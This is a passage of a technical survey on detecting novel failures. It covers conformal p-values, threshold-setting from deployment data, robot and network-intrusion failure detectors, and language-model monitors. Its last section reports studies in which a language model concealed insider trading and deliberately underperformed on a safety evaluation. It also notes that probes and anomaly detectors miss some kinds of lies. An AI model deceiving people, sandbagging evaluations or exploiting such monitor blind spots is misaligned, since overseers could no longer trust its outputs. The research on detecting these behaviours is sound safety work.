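3. The p-value is therefore equally likely to be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), and so on up to 1, and the chance that it is at most t is no more than t. Ties can only raise it.

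The proof doesn't involve novel inputs, so it doesn't limit how many failures a detector misses. A detector that gave every input a random score would have valid p-values, but at a 5% false alarm rate it would miss 95% of failures. A flow that rates house numbers as more normal than CIFAR-10 photographs would give the house numbers high p-values and miss nearly all of them.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, while a factory has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that, if the scores are continuous, the false alarm rate varies between sets according to a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution. Here n is the number of calibration inputs, t is the target rate, and ℓ is t(n + 1) rounded down. With 999 calibration inputs and a target of 5%, the actual rate is usually within about 1.4 points of the target. Low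 targets are harder to meet, and an engineer with 1,600 calibration inputs who aims for 1% can still end up above 1.5%.

A set of 150 normal images is too small to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. The highest threshold we can set from these images is the highest score among them. There is about a 22% chance (0.99^150) that all 150 score below the level that only 1% of normal inputs exceed, in which case even that threshold would flag more than 1% of normal inputs. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 299 images.

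Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that have a chosen probability, such as 90%, of being valid for the engineer's own calibration set. With 1,000 calibration inputs, their correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. These larger p-values make the detector catch fewer novel inputs.

### Testing many inputs at once

A low p-value doesn't mean that an input is probably novel, because false alarms can still outnumber correct flags when failures are rare.

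The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* instead limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are wrong. To keep this rate at or below 10% among m inputs, it sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.1 × k/m. It then flags the k inputs with the lowest p-values.

Statisticians designed the procedure for independent p-values, but conformal p-values are dependent because they share a calibration set. If the calibration scores are unusually low, every new input gets a lower p-value. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate, though again only on average over calibration sets.

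Controlling this rate when failures are rare takes a large calibration set. With 999 calibration inputs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. Among 100,000 inputs, the procedure could flag those with that p-value only if there were at least 1,000 of them. If 100 of the inputs were novel and all scored above every calibration input, about 100 normal inputs would too. That makes only about 200, so the procedure would flag nothing. With 9,999 calibration inputs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0001, and the procedure could flag all 100 novel inputs.

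Other ways of combining p-values can fail. *Fisher's test* adds up the logarithms of a batch's p-values to decide whether the batch contains any novel inputs. If the batch contains only normal inputs and is three times as large as the calibration set, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time in large samples. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is above 71%. The test assumes the p-values are independent, so a calibration error they share looks like many small signs of novelty. Bates and colleagues give a correction that restores the 5% rate in large samples.

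### What deployment data reveal

Unlabelled deployment data change the problem because they may contain the novel inputs. If a share α of deployment inputs is novel, their density is

m(x) = (1 − α)p(x) + αq(x),

where p is the density of normal inputs and q the density of novel ones. Dividing by p(x) gives

m(x)/p(x) = (1 − α) + α q(x)/p(x).

So m(x)/p(x) ranks inputs in the same order as q(x)/p(x), the best possible score for detecting q. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) uses this to reduce detection to ordinary classification, by training a classifier to separate known normal inputs from unlabelled deployment inputs. With enough data, and without any labelled failures, the classifier approaches the best detector for whatever novel inputs the deployment data contain.

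A sensor's normal readings might have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while a failure leaves it stuck near 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A density detector with a 5% false alarm rate flags readings beyond ±1.96 and misses practically every stuck one. But if 10% of deployment readings come from stuck sensors, readings near 0 are about 1.9 times as common as in normal operation. The ideal classifier uses this excess to flag readings between −0.063 and 0.063, which catches about 47% of the stuck ones at the same false alarm rate. No detector that scores one reading at a time can catch more at that rate.

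Deployment data also help with the counterexample by Garov and Chaudhuri in which every novel input is the same point, because a deployment sample would contain that point repeatedly.

If the deployment data contain no novel inputs, the classifier has nothing to learn, and Blanchard and colleagues found AUROCs near 0.5. They therefore propose adding a small amount of uniform noise to the deployment data. This makes the classifier act as a density detector when there are no real novel inputs, and the noise has little effect when there are enough of them. Like other methods that rely on uniform noise, this one works less well in high dimensions.

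### Estimating the miss rate

The same equation holds for anomaly scores. Let F₀(s), F₁(s) and F_m(s) be the shares of normal, novel and deployment inputs that score at most s. Then

F_m(s) = (1 − α)F₀(s) + αF₁(s),

and solving for the novel inputs gives

F₁(s) = [F_m(s) − (1 − α)F₀(s)] / α.

At threshold s, the miss rate is F₁(s), the fraction of novel inputs that score below s. Suppose 10% of deployment inputs are novel, and 86% of all deployment scores and 95% of normal scores fall below the threshold. The miss rate is then (0.86 − 0.9 × 0.95)/0.1 = 0.05, or 5%, and calculating it doesn't require identifying any of the novel inputs.

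*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) uses this to set thresholds. Its algorithm estimates F₀ from normal data and F_m from deployment data, then picks the highest threshold that keeps the estimated miss rate within a chosen limit. The guarantee on misses holds even if the detector is bad, but a bad detector needs such a low threshold that it also flags many normal inputs.

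Dividing by α magnifies sampling errors. If 87% of the sampled deployment scores fall below the threshold instead of 86%, the estimated miss rate rises from 5% to 15%. If 85% do, the estimate is −5%, which is impossible. The same factor of 1/α appears in Blanchard and colleagues' bound on how far a trained detector's miss rate can exceed the best one.

Liu and colleagues proved that the actual miss rate exceeds the chosen limit by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the normal and deployment samples each contain more than

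n = ½ · ln[2/(1 − √(1 − δ))] · (1/ε²) · [(2 − α)/α]²

inputs. For a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, this comes to about 315,000 inputs when 10% are novel and about 35 million when 1% are.

These numbers are conservative. Liu and colleagues simulated data with nine independent measurements, shifting three or four of them by three standard deviations for each novel input. The detector was Isolation Forest, which scores an input by how few random splits of the data isolate it. The table gives averages over 100 runs with a target of catching 98% of novel inputs. The last column gives the false alarm rate of a threshold that catches exactly 98%.

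| Novel share | Inputs in each sample | Novel inputs caught | False alarm rate | False alarm rate, exact threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 71.0% | 3.3% | 10.2% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 93.2% | 6.5% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 100 | 90.7% | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 97.5% | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 97.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

The number of novel inputs in the deployment sample matters most. A sample of 100 with a 1% novel share contains one on average. On six standard data sets, with a target of 95%, false alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%. They were higher on handwritten digits and Tiny ImageNet photographs, where the detectors separated normal and novel inputs less well.

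### Bounding the share of novel inputs

The calculation requires α, which the engineer rarely knows. An upper bound is enough if novel inputs tend to score higher than normal ones, but a loose bound leads to more false alarms. In the example, assuming α is 15% instead of 10% gives an estimated miss rate of (0.86 − 0.85 × 0.95)/0.15 = 35%, so the engineer would lower a threshold that already catches 95% of novel inputs. In Liu and colleagues' tests, overstating α by 0.2 to 1 percentage points raised the false alarm rate by 1 to 33.6 percentage points.

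Understating the share is more dangerous than overstating it. If the engineer assumes 9.5% instead of 10%, the estimated miss rate is 0.3%, so they might raise the threshold and miss more failures.

Deployment data can supply a lower bound on α but not an upper one. If the detector flags a share b of deployment inputs and a share a of normal ones, then

α ≥ (b − a)/(1 − a),

apart from sampling error. In the example, b is 14% and a is 5%, so at least 9.5% of deployment inputs are novel. But the share could also be 30%, if most of the novel inputs had the same distribution as normal ones. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no method can give a useful upper bound that holds for every pair of continuous distributions.

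An upper bound therefore has to come from outside the unlabelled data. Liu and colleagues suggest getting it from expert knowledge, earlier data or inspecting a sample. If a person checks 299 random deployment inputs and finds nothing novel, the share of novel inputs is below 1% with 95% confidence, as long as the person would have recognized one.

### Filtering deployment data to train a detector

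Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, first pick out likely novel inputs from the deployment data, then train a detector on them:

1. They train a classifier on labelled normal data.
2. For each deployment input, they take the label that the classifier predicts and compute the *gradient*, a list of numbers that describes how the training loss would respond to a small change in each weight. They subtract the average gradient of the normal training data.
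3. They find the single direction along which these gradients are largest overall. An input's filtering score is the squared length of its gradient in that direction.
4. They keep the inputs that score above a threshold, such as the level that 95% of normal training inputs stay below.
5. They train a second classifier to separate these candidates from the labelled normal data.

The method works because a classifier that fits normal data well has small gradients on that data, so large gradients that share a direction probably come from novel inputs. Du and colleagues prove that the filter makes few errors if both samples are large, the loss changes smoothly with the weights, some classifier in the family fits normal data almost perfectly, and the deployment data produce gradients sufficiently different from those of normal data. Under these conditions, the second classifier comes close to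 the best available detector. A novel class with the same gradients as a known one would violate the last condition.

When CIFAR-10 was the normal data and textures were the novel images, the filter wrongly kept 1.8% of normal images and missed 17% of novel ones. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, it wrongly kept 3.7% and missed 30%. At the CIFAR-100 rates, about 68% of the images kept would be novel if novel images made up 10% of the deployment data, but only about 16% would be if they made up 1%.

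The next table gives miss rates at a 5% false-alarm rate with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, averaged over five collections of novel images. Novel images made up 10% of the unlabelled data. WOODS is an earlier method that learns from the same unlabelled data without a separate filtering step.

| Detector | Trained on unlabelled data? | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | No | 79.9% |
| Energy | No | 72.1% |
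| ASH | No | 42.8% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 18.9% |
| WOODS | Yes | 7.8% |
| Du and colleagues | Yes | 1.9% |

In each test, the novel images in the unlabelled data came from the same collection as the novel test images. To detect house numbers, for example, the detector trained on a mixture of CIFAR-100 photographs and house numbers. The 1.9% therefore measures how well the method detects a kind of failure that already appears often in the unlabelled data, and isn't comparable with results on kinds absent from all the training data.

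### Abstaining where the training data leave room for doubt

A classifier can also use deployment data to decide when to withhold an answer. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee for this that holds for any distribution of deployment inputs. The guarantee assumes that the correct label of any given input stays the same after deployment, and that the true labelling rule belongs to a known set of rules with finite VC dimension.

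The Rejectron algorithm trains a classifier h on labelled data. It then searches for another classifier that agrees with h on nearly all the training inputs but disagrees with it on many deployment inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers.

Suppose the true rule is that parts within some interval of sizes are sound. In the training data, parts from 2 to 6 cm are sound, and those below 1 cm or above 9 cm are defective. The classifier h accepts sizes from 2 to 6 cm, but a rule that accepts 2 to 8 cm fits the training data equally well. If many deployed parts measure 7.5 cm, the two rules disagree about those parts, so the algorithm abstains between 6 and 8 cm. It still classifies a 4 cm part, because any interval containing 2 and 6 also contains 4.

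The guarantee limits the share of training-like inputs on which the classifier abstains plus the share of deployment inputs that it gets wrong. With n labelled and n unlabelled inputs and a VC dimension of d, this sum shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that it shrinks faster. Halving the sum therefore takes about four times as much data. In ordinary classification, where the distribution doesn't change, errors can shrink in proportion to d/n, so twice as much data is enough to halve them.

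The abstention rate on deployment inputs has no such limit. It is at most the rate on training-like inputs plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, and that distance can be 1. The guarantee also weakens if the labels are noisy. If the best rule has an error rate of η on both distributions, no method can guarantee a sum much smaller than √η, which is 10% when η is 1%.

A version called URejectron needs no labels. It looks for pairs of rules that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many deployment inputs. It may abstain more than necessary. In a test with handwritten letters, it was trained on lower-case letters and then given a mixture of lower and upper case. Most of the letters it abstained on were capitals.

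The approach also works when all the training data are normal. For rules that mark an interval as defective, the algorithm can abstain on any interval that contains more than k deployment inputs and no training inputs, and call everything else normal. It then makes at most k errors. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans showing COVID-19, which might each look normal to a system trained on scans from before 2019 but look suspicious as a group.

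### Drift and the first failure

All these methods attribute differences between the calibration and deployment data to novel inputs, so they go wrong if normal inputs change too. In the earlier example, 95% of normal scores fell below the threshold. Suppose a new lamp reduces this to 94.5%, while the true miss rate stays at 5%. The share of deployment scores below the threshold falls from 86% to 85.55%, and the estimated miss rate falls to 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate.

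The normal data can also be unrepresentative from the start. Tamang and colleagues give the example of collecting handwriting samples and discarding illegible characters, even though some characters are more likely than others to be illegible. A threshold calibrated on the remaining samples would give too many false alarms on ordinary handwriting.

Conformal p-values can allow for some drift. *ConfHit* (2026), which uses them in generative design, notes that researchers have extended them to covariate shift. The usual method gives more weight to calibration inputs of kinds that have become more common. But if an engineer estimates the weights from deployment data that include failures, normal calibration inputs that resemble the failures get more weight. This raises the failures' p-values, which makes the failures harder to catch.

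The guarantees on miss rates also assume that future failures will come from the same distribution as those in the deployment sample. Liu and colleagues say this assumption suits a survey of insects in streams, where the same unfamiliar species keep turning up, but not an adversary who changes tactics. Goldwasser and colleagues allow an adversary to choose the deployment inputs, but only because their algorithm sees those inputs before deciding where to abstain.

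Learning from deployment data can't help catch the first instance of a new failure. When the first flipped nut arrives, the data contain no others, so only the original detector can catch it. If one nut in 10,000 is flipped and a method needs 100 examples, the factory will have made about a million nuts before the method can help. Rechecking old data can still be useful. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking an image filter's past decisions daily, so that a site can remove offensive images it has already let through. A factory could similarly recall a batch of nuts, but a later check can't undo a car's collision with an unfamiliar obstacle.

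## Tests on new failures in robots, computer networks and language models

Robots that learn by imitation are a direct test of whether a detector can catch unfamiliar failures. They train on demonstrations of a task done correctly, so any failure is of a kind absent from training. They can also fail at a single task in many ways. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to put a square nut on a peg in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* In different runs, the robot dropped the nut early, dropped it late, left it tilted on the peg or never picked it up.

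### Robot detectors trained only on successes

Their detector, FAIL-Detect, runs alongside the robot's *policy*, the network that turns camera images and sensor readings into actions. At each step, the detector condenses the images and readings into a vector O and computes a score. The most consistent of the nine scores they compared, logpZO, works as follows:

1. For each observation O from a successful run, the training program draws a random noise vector Z and mixes the two in varying proportions.
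2. A network learns to predict the difference Z − O from the mixture and its proportions.
3. For a new observation, the detector adds the network's prediction for the unmixed O to O itself. The score is the squared length of the result.

The score mainly measures how wrong the network's prediction is on unfamiliar observations. The noise Z averages zero whatever the observation O is, so the best prediction of Z − O from O alone is −O, and adding this to O gives zero. Xu and colleagues instead interpret the result as a noise vector that is longer for less likely observations. That interpretation would make sense if the detector moved from O to the noise in many small steps, but their method takes a single step.

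This makes it similar to *random network distillation*, the other score that did well. One network with fixed random weights turns each input into a list of numbers, and a second learns from successful runs to reproduce those numbers. A large mismatch suggests the input is unfamiliar.

Scores also rise and fall during a normal run, so FAIL-Detect uses a threshold that varies with time:

threshold at time t = μ_t + h · s_t.

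Here μ_t is the average score at time t in one group of successful runs, and s_t sets how much variation to allow at that time. For each run in a second group of successful runs, the method finds the largest deviation from μ_t, in units of s_t. It then sets h so that 95% of these largest deviations fall below it.

Suppose the score averages 2 while the arm approaches an object, with s_t equal to 1, and 10 while it grips the object, with s_t equal to 4. If h is 1.5, the thresholds are 3.5 and 16. A score of 8 triggers an alarm during the approach but not during the grip, whereas a constant threshold of 16 would miss it in both phases. Because h depends on the largest deviation in each calibration run, the conformal guarantee covers the whole run. On average, at most 5% of new successful runs should cross the threshold at any point, if they are exchangeable with the calibration runs.

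Xu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks and on two tasks with a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. To change the conditions in simulation, they raised the camera by 10 cm partway through a run. To change them on the real robot, they started with a crumpled towel next to an unfamiliar spatula, or replaced the usual white or gray cleaning towel with a green one.

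The best score in each test averaged a *balanced accuracy* of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes accepted, so the miss rate and false alarm rate add up to about 48% in simulation and 52% on the real robot. If the false alarm rate in simulation had been 5%, the detector would have missed about 43% of failures. These figures are somewhat favourable, because an engineer could not have known in advance which score would be best for each test.

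In simulation, thresholds set under ordinary conditions still worked after the camera moved. On the real robot, they sometimes led to alarms on nearly every run in the new conditions, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of those successes were slow or jerky enough to count as failures.

Thresholds set using successes from the new conditions worked better, but there were few such runs. For the crumpled towel, only 13 were available to set h. Even if h were the largest deviation among them, one new success in 14, or about 7%, would exceed it on average, so the 5% target could not be met.

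### Unfamiliar runs that succeed

A robot can often cope with an unfamiliar situation, in which case an alarm is unnecessary. Römer, Kobras and colleagues tested this in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), using a simulated robot that pushes two blocks into boxes of matching colours. They changed the block sizes and box positions in 300 of 400 test runs. The robot succeeded in 57% of the changed runs and failed in 11% of the unchanged ones.

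A perfect novelty detector, one that flagged all the changed runs and no others, would have caught 129 of the 140 failures. It would also have raised false alarms on 171 of the 260 successes, giving it a balanced accuracy of only 0.63.

Römer and colleagues tried to avoid such false alarms with FIPER, a detector that raises an alarm only if two scores are both high. The first score measures how unfamiliar the observations are, using random network distillation on the policy's own features. The second measures the uncertainty in the policy's choice of next action.

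To compute the second score, FIPER generates many candidate actions for the same observation, sorts them into bins and computes their entropy. The candidates' spread alone is a poor guide because a robot may have two equally good ways around an obstacle. If 32 candidates split evenly between one bin for "left" and one for "right", the entropy is 0.69 nats, compared with 2.77 nats if they fall evenly into 16 bins.

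The table gives averages over five tasks (three simulated and two real) for FIPER and for a version that raises an alarm if either score is high.

| Threshold | Both high: failures caught | Both high: false alarms | Either high: failures caught | Either high: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set separately for each moment | 91% | 35% | 100% | 95% |
| Time-varying, set for whole runs | 72% | 16% | 98% | 82% |
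| Constant | 59% | 13% | 93% | 57% |

Römer and colleagues aimed for false alarm rates between 1% and 10%. The thresholds in the first row don't guarantee such a rate over a whole run, because each moment gives another chance of a false alarm. The thresholds in the other two rows do, but only for successful runs under ordinary conditions, and many of the test runs had changed conditions.

They chose the type of threshold and the number of recent steps to include by test performance, and use the first row as their main result. FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 0.78, compared with 0.69 for their own implementation of logpZO. On the block-pushing task, however, FIPER scored 0.66 and logpZO 0.67, hardly better than the perfect novelty detector. Requiring both scores to be high can also miss failures, since a policy that confidently does the wrong thing may have a low action score.

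### World models and known failures

A *world model* is a network that predicts what a robot's cameras and sensors will record next. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, trained one on ordinary runs in which a technician remotely operated a two-armed robot to plug in data-centre cables. They left all failures, mostly dropped cables, out of the training data. They used the model's estimate of its uncertainty as the anomaly score and set a target false alarm rate of 15%.

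| Score | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| World-model uncertainty | 95.1% | 12.1% |
| logpZO | 91.3% | 13.2% |
| World-model prediction error | 87.5% | 11.7% |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 45.8% | 19.4% |

These percentages are averages over 32 ways of choosing the calibration runs, but the test had only nine failures and seven ordinary runs. The 3.8-percentage-point difference between the first two scores is about a third of one failure. The gap between world-model uncertainty and reconstruction error is more convincing because it is four or five failures.

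In one failed run, the uncertainty rose sharply before the robot dropped the cable. Once the cable was out of view, the uncertainty returned to normal, because the robot again looked like one that had not yet picked up a cable. A detector that checked only the end of the run would have missed the failure. Ward and colleagues avoided this by using the highest smoothed score from the whole run.

In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) added known failures to this approach. Their robot reads industrial gauges with a camera. The researchers trained one world model on 14 videos of successful readings and another on 14 videos of known failures, in which the gauge was out of view, partly hidden or seen from too wide an angle. They left videos with glare, shadows or blur out of training.

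Each model flags a video if its prediction error exceeds a threshold set on the model's own kind of data. The detector then combines the two results.

| Success model | Failure model | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Flags | Success |
| Flags | Accepts | Known failure |
| Flags | Flags | Unknown failure |

With thresholds at the level that 90% of calibration videos stayed below, the success model flagged 50 of the 53 withheld videos, and the failure model flagged 48 of those 50. The detector therefore correctly labelled those 48 as unknown failures but mislabelled the other two as known failures. Neither model flagged the remaining three videos, and the rule in the table has no label for that case. The detector also correctly labelled 34 of 37 known failures and 41 of 45 successes.

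Training on known failures didn't help catch unknown ones, since the success model alone flagged just as many. But this training does let the robot respond differently to different problems. For example, it records a blocked gauge and returns later, but if the image is blurry, it zooms in and tries again.

The second model does add another source of error. Raising both thresholds to the 95% level reduced the number of correctly labelled successes from 41 to 34. The success model accepts more videos at that level, which should reduce false alarms, but the failure model no longer flagged some of the successes. The success model also caught fewer unknown failures, 46 instead of 50.

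A Mahalanobis score seemed to do even better, flagging all 53 unknown failures at every threshold. However, its reported accuracy on successes exactly matched each threshold (90%, 95% and 100%). These figures look more like calibration targets than results on new videos, especially since 90% of 45 videos would be 40.5. Ho and colleagues warn that this score tended to overfit the calibration data.

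The withheld failures were also less dangerous than the known ones. Glare and blur prevent the robot from reading the gauge, while the known failures lead to wrong readings. The test therefore provides little evidence about new failures that make the robot misread a clear image.

### New tasks and new kinds of robot failure

Other robot studies withhold tasks from training instead of kinds of failure. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on successful and failed runs, using the internal features of a model that follows written instructions, and tests it on tasks absent from training. *ActProbe* (2026) predicts failures from the actions a policy generates, and reports a 9.0% lead in AUROC for early detection on unseen tasks. These tests may not show whether a detector can catch new kinds of failure, because a robot can fail at a new task in a familiar way, such as dropping a bottle when the detector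 has already learned from dropped cups.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a different approach, *Sentinel*, which uses separate detectors for two broad kinds of failure. The first detects erratic behaviour by measuring how much the policy's planned actions change from one moment to the next. The second uses a model that processes images and text to judge whether the robot is making progress. A robot that steadily repeats a useless movement might pass the first check but fail the second. The thesis acknowledges that these two categories may not cover every failure.

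### Computer networks

Network intrusion detectors also face unfamiliar failures, as well as adversaries who can change their methods. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that anomaly detectors had done well in research but were rarely used in real networks. They pointed out that machine learning is better at finding more examples of something familiar than at finding something new. Spam filters, for example, learn from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail.

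They gave several reasons why intrusion detection is harder:

- *Mistakes are expensive.* A bad product recommendation costs little, but an analyst has to investigate each false alarm. With a million connections a day, even a 0.1% false alarm rate produces about 1,000 false alarms.
- *Normal traffic varies enormously.* The amount of data and the length of connections can change greatly within hours. Averaging over longer periods makes traffic look steadier, but can hide a short attack.
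- *Unusual traffic may be harmless.* A new backup program can look as strange as data theft. An alarm that says only that traffic is unusual leaves the operator to work out what it means.
- *Realistic test data are scarce.* Real traffic contains private information, so researchers have often used simulated or outdated collections.

Simulated traffic can contain accidental clues, like the hard outlines of objects pasted into photographs. Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan found such clues in 2003 in a widely used collection from 1999. Each packet has a field that limits how many times routers can forward it, and some values of this field occurred only in attacks. A detector could therefore catch attacks by checking for those values, even though they had nothing to do with the attackers' aims.

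To improve anomaly detection, Sommer and Paxson recommended choosing a narrow class of attacks, working out why the chosen features should reveal them, and examining the detector's mistakes. The advice to choose a narrow class resembles the theoretical result that guarantees require a specified family of failures.

Testing a detector on a different network can show whether it has learned accidental clues. In *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), Siamak Layeghy and Marius Portmann trained seven models on one collection of traffic at a time and tested them on others. None of the models worked well across all four collections. Swapping the training and test collections could change the results greatly. Methods trained without attack labels generally transferred better than those trained with them.

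Such a test changes the normal traffic as well as the attacks, so poor results don't necessarily mean the detector misses new kinds of attack. Withholding one kind of attack from training and testing on the same network separates the two problems. Ye and colleagues did this with their radio measurements. In both studies, training on labelled attacks could make the detector less reliable in conditions the labels didn't cover.

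### Language models

Detectors for language models can use the text a model produces or its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations, often just a weighted sum of them. Training a probe usually requires labelled examples, such as answers labelled honest or dishonest.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues tested whether probes trained on scripted dishonesty could recognize less scripted cases. One training set paired simple statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest, and another used short role-playing scenarios. In some of the tests, the language model Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

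The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. But if only one response in 10,000 were deceptive, about 99% of the responses it flagged would be false alarms. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also consider the probe's performance insufficient for a robust defence against deception.

The probe had trained on examples of deception, so only the settings were new, not the general category. Results were less encouraging in a broader test, *Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues. It contains 72,863 honest and dishonest responses from four models, in seven data sets that differ in why the model lies and what it lies about. The three detection methods tested, some of which used activations, consistently failed to detect some kinds of lie, especially when the conversation alone wasn't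 enough to tell whether the model was lying.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions With Activation Probes* (2025), Alex McKenzie and colleagues trained probes for harmful conversations on generated examples and found that they also worked well on several collections of real conversations. As with the deception probes, the training examples came from the same broad category as the test examples.

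Anomaly scores on activations don't require examples of the failure, but they have been less consistent. David Johnston and colleagues tested them in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), using models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. The detectors learned from activations in the usual context and had to flag those from the unusual one. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

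This requirement is harder to meet than the one for the deception probes, because the detector has no labels to show which differences matter. An unfamiliar name or topic can change a model's activations even if its answer is honest. There is also no particular reason to expect a probe trained on lies to respond to a harmful but honest mistake. The two sets of results come from different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't directly measure how much labels help a probe.

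### What was new in each test

The next table compares the tests by what was absent from training and how far the new inputs were from normal data. The distances are rough judgements because the studies use no common measure.

| Test | New kind of failure? | Distance from normal data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | Yes, all failures | Mixed, from a tilted nut to an unfamiliar towel | About half-way between guessing and perfect |
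| Dropped cables | Yes, all failures | Near at first, then plainly different | Nearly all caught, in a very small test |
| Gauges with glare, shadow or blur | Yes | Familiar object, clearly different image | 50 of 53 flagged |
| Robots on unseen tasks | Not necessarily | Often a new scene with familiar kinds of error | Better than competing detectors in *ActProbe* |
| Attacks on another network | Sometimes | Normal traffic changes too | No model worked across all collections |
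| Deception in new settings | No, deception was in training | New setting, related behaviour | 95% to 99% caught at 1% false alarms on ordinary chat |
| Unusual contexts in "quirky" models | Yes | Can be near in text but different in activations | Varied by model and task |

In the strongest result for language models, the deception probe recognized a familiar category in new settings, whereas in the strongest robot results, the detectors flagged kinds of failure for which they had no examples. The gauge test is the clearest case of a withheld category, but glare and blur are easy to distinguish from a clear image. Failures that leave the input looking almost normal, such as a confident but wrong movement or a lie that nothing in the conversation reveals, remain harder to catch.
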